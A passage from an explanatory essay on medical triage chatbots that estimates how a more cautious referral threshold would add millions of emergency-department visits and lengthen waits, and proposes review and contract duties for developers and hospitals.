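Because the alternatives differ so much, one miss rate can't suit every service. Bontrup likewise recommends choosing error margins for each setting. A buyer should at least test the assistant against what its own patients use now, such as the existing advice line or a search engine.

### One model, millions of conversations

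A paramedic who misjudges an injury affects one patient, while a model can repeat the same mistake with thousands. A change to its threshold also affects every user on the same day.

To see how much a change in caution could matter, suppose that:

- 40 million American adults, or about 15 percent, each ask a chatbot twice a year whether they need care
- 5 percent of these consultations concern emergencies
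- the chatbot moves from setting B to the more cautious setting A
- one in three of the additional people it refers makes a trip to an emergency department that they wouldn't otherwise have made
- American emergency departments already receive 155 million visits a year

Setting A refers 1,500 more people per 10,000, which comes to 12 million more referrals and 4 million more visits a year. About 200,000 of those visits would be for real emergencies and 3.8 million would be unnecessary. Total visits would rise by 2.6 percent.

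Even a small rise in arrivals can lengthen waits considerably, because many departments have little spare capacity. If a department can treat 200 patients a day and 190 arrive, a rise of 2.6 percent brings the number to 195. In the simplest models of queues, the average wait is proportional to the share of capacity in use divided by the share that is free. That ratio goes from 95/5 to 97.5/2.5, so the wait roughly doubles. Real departments can call in more staff, so the effect would probably be smaller on most days, but it could be larger on a winter night, when many of the additional patients arrive together.

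At this scale there are still 19 unnecessary trips for each emergency caught, the same as for 10,000 people, but each additional trip does more harm as emergency departments fill up. Hospitals see the same effect after a bombing. A developer that copies how one quiet hospital weighs unnecessary trips against missed emergencies will set the wrong threshold for a whole country. This is another reason to take the designer's point of view in the moral proxy problem.

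So far there is little evidence that chatbots are crowding emergency departments. MDLinx's *Is AI sending too many people to the ER?* reports that doctors are debating the question, but Bean and colleagues did not find that people who used a model rated their scenarios as significantly more urgent than the control group did. LaingBuisson News' *AI driving changes in how patients seek medical care* (2026) describes a British survey of 2,000 people in which AI use led to both delayed treatment and unnecessary appointments.

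Repeated misses may be harder to notice than crowded waiting rooms. If one in 10,000 of the 80 million consultations describes an asthma attack that the model misjudges, 8,000 people a year will get the same bad advice. They would be spread across thousands of hospitals, none of which would see enough cases to suspect the chatbot.

However, a developer can correct a repeated error everywhere at once, while retraining every paramedic in a country takes years. Models are also less consistent than this example suggests. In Bean and colleagues' trial, two people described a bleed around the brain to the model in very similar words, and one received advice to seek emergency care while the other received advice to lie down in a dark room.

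A contract can use the developer's advantage. After any confirmed miss, the seller should search for similar conversations, contact the people who may still be in danger and tell every other customer using the same model. The seller should introduce changes to the caution level in a few areas first and compare emergency arrivals there with those elsewhere.

### What still applies

The trauma surgeons' practice of stating limits for undertriage and overtriage together still applies despite these differences. The American College of Surgeons could drop its percentage limits in 2022 because it still sends reviewers to trauma centres. No such reviewers visit the developers of public chatbots, so published limits matter more for them.

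The other is the duty to review cases, although no organisation can do it alone. A trauma centre records both the triage decision and the patient's outcome. With a chatbot, the developer has the conversation and a hospital may have the outcome, so the duty has to include sharing this information, with the patient's permission.
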